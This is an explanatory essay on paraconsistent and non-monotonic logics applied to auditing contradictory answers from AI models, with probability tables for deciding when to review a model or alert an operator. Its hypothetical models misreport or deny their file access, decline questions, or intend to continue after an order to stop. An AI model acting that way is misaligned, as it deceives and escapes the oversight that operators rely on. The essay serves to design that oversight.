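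However, the logic is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion. The review followed from c and its rule until the model answered "not c" to the second user. If the model later denies i to another user, the alert no longer follows either, as in exactly true logic.

### Priest's reassurance

Minimally inconsistent LP permits more inferences than LP, but Priest proved that if a set of premises does not entail every statement in LP, it does not do so in minimally inconsistent LP either. He called this property Reassurance. It has a short proof for a register with finitely many simple statements.

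If LP does not derive everything from the register, then some interpretation makes every entry hold but gives some sentence the value 0. At least one simple statement, say q, is not a glut in that interpretation, because if all the simple statements had the value 0.5, every sentence would too. If the interpretation is not minimally inconsistent, we can replace it with one that has only some of the same gluts, and repeat. The replacements must eventually end, and none makes q a glut. In the final interpretation q is 1 or 0, so either "not q" or q has the value 0 and does not follow.

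Reassurance is harder to prove for claims about "all" or "some" things. According to Crabbé's *Reassurance via translation* (2012), Priest first proved it for languages with a finite number of predicates and no function symbols, which are expressions such as "the owner of". Priest later changed his definition of minimality, and Crabbé (2011) found counterexamples to Reassurance under the new definition. Crabbé then repaired the definition and extended the proof to languages with function symbols but without identity. He thinks Reassurance is likely to fail under any reasonable definition if a language has both function symbols and identity. The entry "the owner of this file is the owner of that one" uses both, so an auditor who needs such entries should not rely on Reassurance.

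Batens (2000), in *Minimally abnormal models in some adaptive logics*, asks for a stronger property. For every interpretation the logic ignores, it should select another that justifies ignoring it. Batens reports that Priest's logic lacks this property because of how it measures abnormality, and that correcting the measure restores it. For a finite list of simple statements, the replacement argument above supplies the justification, so the property must fail in other cases.

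### When a contradiction is one of two possibilities

A logic can avoid entailing everything and still lead from truth to untruth. In *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, Beall (2012) points out that minimally inconsistent LP infers h from "(c and not c) or h", which LP itself does not permit. The premise holds in some interpretations without gluts, so the logic considers only those. In them "c and not c" has the value 0, so h must be 1. But if c really is a glut and there is no flood, the premise is true and h is not.

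The objection does not affect the register as it stands, because the register already contains both c and "not c". Every interpretation therefore makes c a glut, and adding "(c and not c) or h" would not imply that there is a flood. The danger arises when someone knows the "or" statement but not which half is true. Suppose a nightly job has failed, and engineers have ruled out every explanation except two. Either the access policy both permits and forbids the job to read a file, or the server room is flooded. In minimally inconsistent LP, it follows that there is a flood. Beall compares this to the case of someone whom theists have convinced that some god exists, but not which one. A person might similarly have good reason to think that one of several apparent absurdities is true.

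The same example shows that a conclusion reached in steps in this logic may not follow from the original premises. From "c and not c" the auditor can infer "(c and not c) or h", and from that sentence alone, h. But h does not follow from "c and not c". This matters for software because programs often save intermediate results. If one program sends only "(c and not c) or h" to another, the second will report a flood that the first would not have reported. To prevent this, the first program would have to send the original premises as well.

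Beall considers limiting minimally inconsistent LP to theories that contain at least one half of each of their "or" statements. But LP includes "A or not A" for every statement A, so such a theory would already contain at least one of the two, leaving nothing to infer. He concludes that minimally inconsistent LP is either inadequate as a universal logic or unnecessary.

Priest (2012), in *The sun may not, indeed, rise tomorrow*, accepts that the logic can lead from truth to untruth. He replies that non-monotonic logics are inductive, like the inference that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has always risen, and writes, "This is not a bug of such logics; it is a feature."

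*On Priest on nonmonotonic and inductive logic* (Restall 2016) shows that this goes too far, since some non-monotonic logics do preserve truth. Minimally inconsistent LP is one of them if no contradictions are actually true, because the actual world then corresponds to an interpretation without gluts, and no interpretation is more consistent than that. An auditor who treats conflicting answers only as recorded information can therefore set Beall's objection aside. The auditor's premises may still be false, but if they are true, the conclusion will be true as well.

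For people who accept true contradictions, Restall suggests dividing the vocabulary into two parts. The logic treats gluts in the first part as normal and minimises only those in the second. If the auditor puts c in the first part, "(c and not c) or h" no longer yields the flood, while the alert still follows from i. But then the review would not have followed from c even before the second user's answer, because c might have been a glut from the start. The auditor would be giving up a useful rule to guard against a rare mistake.

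### Conclusions that may have to be withdrawn

Adaptive logics, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered, also interpret premises by default "as consistently as possible", in his phrase. They describe the reasoning as it happens, which is closer to what a program does than surveying all interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three components: a weak logic whose inferences are always allowed, a set of abnormalities (usually contradictions) that the reasoner assumes do not occur, and a strategy for dealing with those that do.

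The encyclopedia's worked example is abstract, but the following register has the same structure. Its "if" is the material conditional.

- The model can read outside files.
- If it can read outside files, it can read the payroll file.
- If it can read the payroll file, it can see salaries.
- The model cannot see salaries.
- Either the model can see salaries or a clerk must prepare the pay report.

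From the last two entries, a program infers that a clerk must prepare the report, on the condition that "the model can see salaries" is not a glut. It then infers from the other entries that the model can see salaries. This contradicts the fourth entry, so the condition fails and the program withdraws its conclusion about the clerk, even though nobody has added an entry.

Minimally inconsistent LP gives the same final answer here. The glut could be any of the three statements about access, and if it is the one about salaries, the clerk may not be needed.

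A conclusion about a pay report is easy to withdraw, but an operator's alert can't be taken back once it has been read, and a company can't undo a leak that follows a skipped review. An auditor could therefore let provisional conclusions trigger precautions at once, but relax precautions only after the program has finished checking. If the register contains general claims, the program may never finish, because some adaptive logics have no procedure that eventually confirms every valid inference.

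### Leaving the choice to the auditor

Beall (2011), in *Multiple-conclusion LP and default classicality*, keeps LP monotonic but allows the conclusion of an inference to be a set of options, at least one of which must hold if the premises do. For the alert, the two options are a and "i and not i", both of which LP already left open.

Beall proves that this works in general. A conclusion follows classically from some premises exactly when LP lets us infer from them that the conclusion holds or that some contradiction "p and not p" holds, where p is a simple statement in the premises. A program could thus draw classical conclusions and list with each the contradictions that might undermine it. For the alert, the relevant contradiction is "i and not i", which nothing in the register supports. For the review and the flood, it is "c and not c", which the register already contains, so the auditor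 has no reason to conclude r or h.

Logic does not determine which option to choose. Beall thinks people choose by other principles, chiefly that one should reject contradictions unless there is pressure to accept them. If they later find such pressure, they choose again from the original options. In the case of the failed nightly job, the engineers would have two possibilities to investigate.

That is better than announcing a flood, but it depends on someone investigating. If engineers automate the choice with the rule "take the consistent option whenever there is one", the program will announce the flood.

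### Declaring statements consistent

Beall (2013), in *Shrieking against gluts*, recommends explosive rules for selected statements. He calls them shriek rules, after the exclamation mark in "c!", which abbreviates "c and not c". In his view, they express a judgement that a particular subject is consistent and are not part of logic. Beall (2013), in *A simple approach towards recapturing consistent theories in paraconsistent settings*, demonstrates the method on arithmetic. Adding a shriek rule for each standard axiom leaves only the classical interpretations and the one in which everything is both true and false. A mathematician who adopts LP can therefore recover classical arithmetic.

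In the register, a shriek rule for i restores the alert. A shriek rule for a does not, since i could still be 0.5 while a is 0. The auditor therefore has to attach the rule to i, the statement that the model can contradict. A shriek rule for c would make every statement follow immediately.

Carnielli and Rodrigues's marker for settled statements has the same effect on the alert when the auditor attaches it to i. In logics with a consistency marker, any classical inference becomes valid once the right statements are marked. A program could mark every statement by default and remove the marker from any statement that appears in the log alongside its negation. For the original register, this produces the alert without the review or the flood, as minimally inconsistent LP does. But in the payroll example, no statement appears in the log alongside its negation, so the program would leave all the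 markers in place and derive everything. Adaptive logic avoids this because it also takes account of contradictions that follow from the entries.

Some philosophers doubt that shriek rules explain what people mean when they call something "just true". In *Shrieking in the Face of Vengeance*, Scharp imagines one speaker saying that general relativity is both true and not true, and another replying that it is just true. He argues that, on Beall's account, the second speaker is discussing a different theory, general relativity with shriek rules added, so the two do not really disagree. *Shrieking, Just False and Exclusion* also argues that the rules fail to solve the problem of "just false". These are serious objections to an account of ordinary English, but they matter less to an auditor, who can write the rules into the register explicitly, whether or not speakers imply them.

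### A separate conditional and Curry's paradox

An auditor could instead rewrite both rules with a new conditional that obeys modus ponens. As with Jaśkowski's conditional, the alert and the review would then follow, but arbitrary conclusions would not. A rule to skip the review would also take effect, and a later denial of i would not cancel the alert.

Priest has long used a separate conditional, but it does not fit the auditor's rules well. Beall explains in *Shrieking against gluts* that such a conditional is true only if its first part is logically sufficient for its second. He makes this point to object to using the conditional to say that a statement is just false, but it seems to apply equally to the auditor's rules. "If the model means to continue after an order to stop, someone must alert an operator" is a company policy, and the model's intention is not logically sufficient for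 the duty to alert an operator.

A weaker conditional has to survive Curry's paradox. Suppose that a model gives the answer "If this answer is true, then the server room is flooded", and call the answer k. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* then runs as follows, with the flood in place of its example that time is infinite:

1. Suppose that k is true.
2. Then, if k is true, the server room is flooded. (This is what k states.)
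3. The server room is flooded. (From lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
4. So if k is true, the server room is flooded. (Lines 1 to 3 derived the flood from the supposition.)
5. k is true. (Line 4 is exactly what k states.)
6. The server room is flooded. (From lines 4 and 5, by modus ponens.)

The argument never uses "not", so tolerating contradictions does not by itself block it. One common response is to restrict how often a proof may use a supposition. Lines 2 and 3 both depend on line 1, so the proof cannot reach line 4 if line 1 may be used only once.

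LP's own conditional avoids the paradox. With it, k amounts to "k is not true, or the server room is flooded". If h is 0 and k is 0.5, the two sides match, because the larger of 0.5 and 0 is 0.5. Line 3 then fails because modus ponens is invalid in LP, which is also why the alert is lost. Beall warns that adding new logical vocabulary can bring such paradoxes back.

Most registers have an easier solution than a new theory of conditionals. The paradox needs a sentence that refers to its own truth, and entries about files and orders to stop do not refer to their own truth. If a program stores an answer like k as quoted text and does not reason from it, the register can use a conditional with ordinary rules.

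The auditor could also leave conditionals out of the register and instruct the program to add the entry a whenever the register contains i. Beall mentions a similar rule in the theory of knowledge, which lets us infer A from "someone knows that A". An instruction like this cannot be part of a longer sentence, and it does not let anyone infer "not i" from "not a", but neither is necessary for the alert.

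### Rules about what the model has said

All these methods make the alert depend on the status of i and the review on the status of c. A rule can instead depend on the log, such as "if the model has ever reported c, review its access". Once the log contains that report, the rule takes effect whether c is true, false or both. The most similar conditional in logic is Jaśkowski's "if some participant says A, then B".

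Such a rule still needs modus ponens, and in LP "the log contains a report of c" could be both true and false, like any other statement. But the auditor has good reason to use classical logic here, because the computer either stored the line or did not, and the model cannot change that by giving another answer. In his work on recapturing consistent theories, Beall considers it legitimate to use classical logic for one subject while regarding LP as the correct logic overall.

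The methods differ most clearly if the model later denies i to another user:

| Method | Alert at first? | Review at first? | After the model denies i |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | No | No | Still no alert |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | Yes | No | The alert no longer follows |
| Shriek rule or marker for i | Yes | No | Everything follows |
| Separate conditional | Yes | Yes | The alert still follows |
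| Rules about the log | Yes | Yes | The alert still follows |

A rule about the log can fail because a model that never reports c never triggers it. If a model with access denies it in 70% of conversations, and its answers are independent, the chance of ten denials in a row is less than 3%. But if training has taught it to deny access every time, asking more questions will not help. A model that declines to answer also does not trigger the rule. The auditor therefore also needs rules about events that do not depend on the model's reports, such as an observed file access or a month without a permissions test.

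The rule can also apply too often. A careless program might log a line of role-play as a report, and even sincere answers produce false alarms. In the earlier invented example, models without access answered "yes" 30% of the time. If the auditor asks each of them ten independent questions, about 97% will say "yes" at least once. A rule that applies if a model ever says "yes" will therefore apply to almost every model once the auditor has asked enough questions.

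### Probabilities and costs

Whether those false alarms are acceptable depends on how the burden of a review compares with the harm it prevents. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the harm from failing to review a model with access is 50 times the burden of a review. As in the earlier example of a one-hour review, the review is worthwhile when the probability of c is above 1/50, or 2%. This assumes that a review always finds the problem. If reviews find only 80% of problems, the threshold rises to 2.5%.

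LP's truth values do not supply this probability. When the register contains both answers, c has the value 0.5 whatever else the auditor knows. In the invented example, a "yes" and a "no" together have a likelihood ratio of 3/7. An auditor who began with a probability of 10% should lower it to about 4.5%, which still makes a review worthwhile, while one who began with 2% should lower it to about 0.9%, which does not. The right decision differs even though the entries and their truth values are the same. A dialetheist can use the same calculation if the loss depends only on whether c is true, and not on whether "not c" is also true.

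The calculation also shows how to improve a rule about the log. Suppose a company has 1,000 deployed models, 20 of them have access they should not have, and all their answers are independent. The table gives the average results of five policies.

| Policy | Reviews | Models with access missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review no models | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Review every model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
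| Ask once, review after a "yes" | 312 | 2 | 412 |
| Ask ten times, review after any "yes" | 972 | Almost 0 | 972 |
| Ask ten times, review after six or more | 66 | 0.03 | 68 |

Asking once produces 294 false alarms and only 18 useful reviews, but it still costs less than half as much as reviewing every model or none. Asking ten times and reacting to any "yes" wastes most of the extra information that counting the answers would use. The last row is too optimistic for real models, because one model's answers are often not independent.

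A threshold of six in ten would work badly for intentions. In the earlier example, a model that meant to continue after an order to stop admitted it in only 2% of conversations, so it would almost never reach the threshold. But a harmless model made a false admission in only 0.1%, so one admission and one denial raised the probability of the intention from 1% to about 17%. If missing a problem is 50 times as bad as raising an alert, a single admission is enough to justify the alert.

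Even then, the auditor needs to know how many conversations the log covers. In 1,000 independent conversations, about 63% of harmless models would make at least one false admission, so learning only that a model has admitted the intention at least once would raise the probability that it has the intention from 1% to about 1.6%, which is below the threshold. The number of admissions is much more informative, since a model with the intention would make about 20 on average and a harmless one would make about one.
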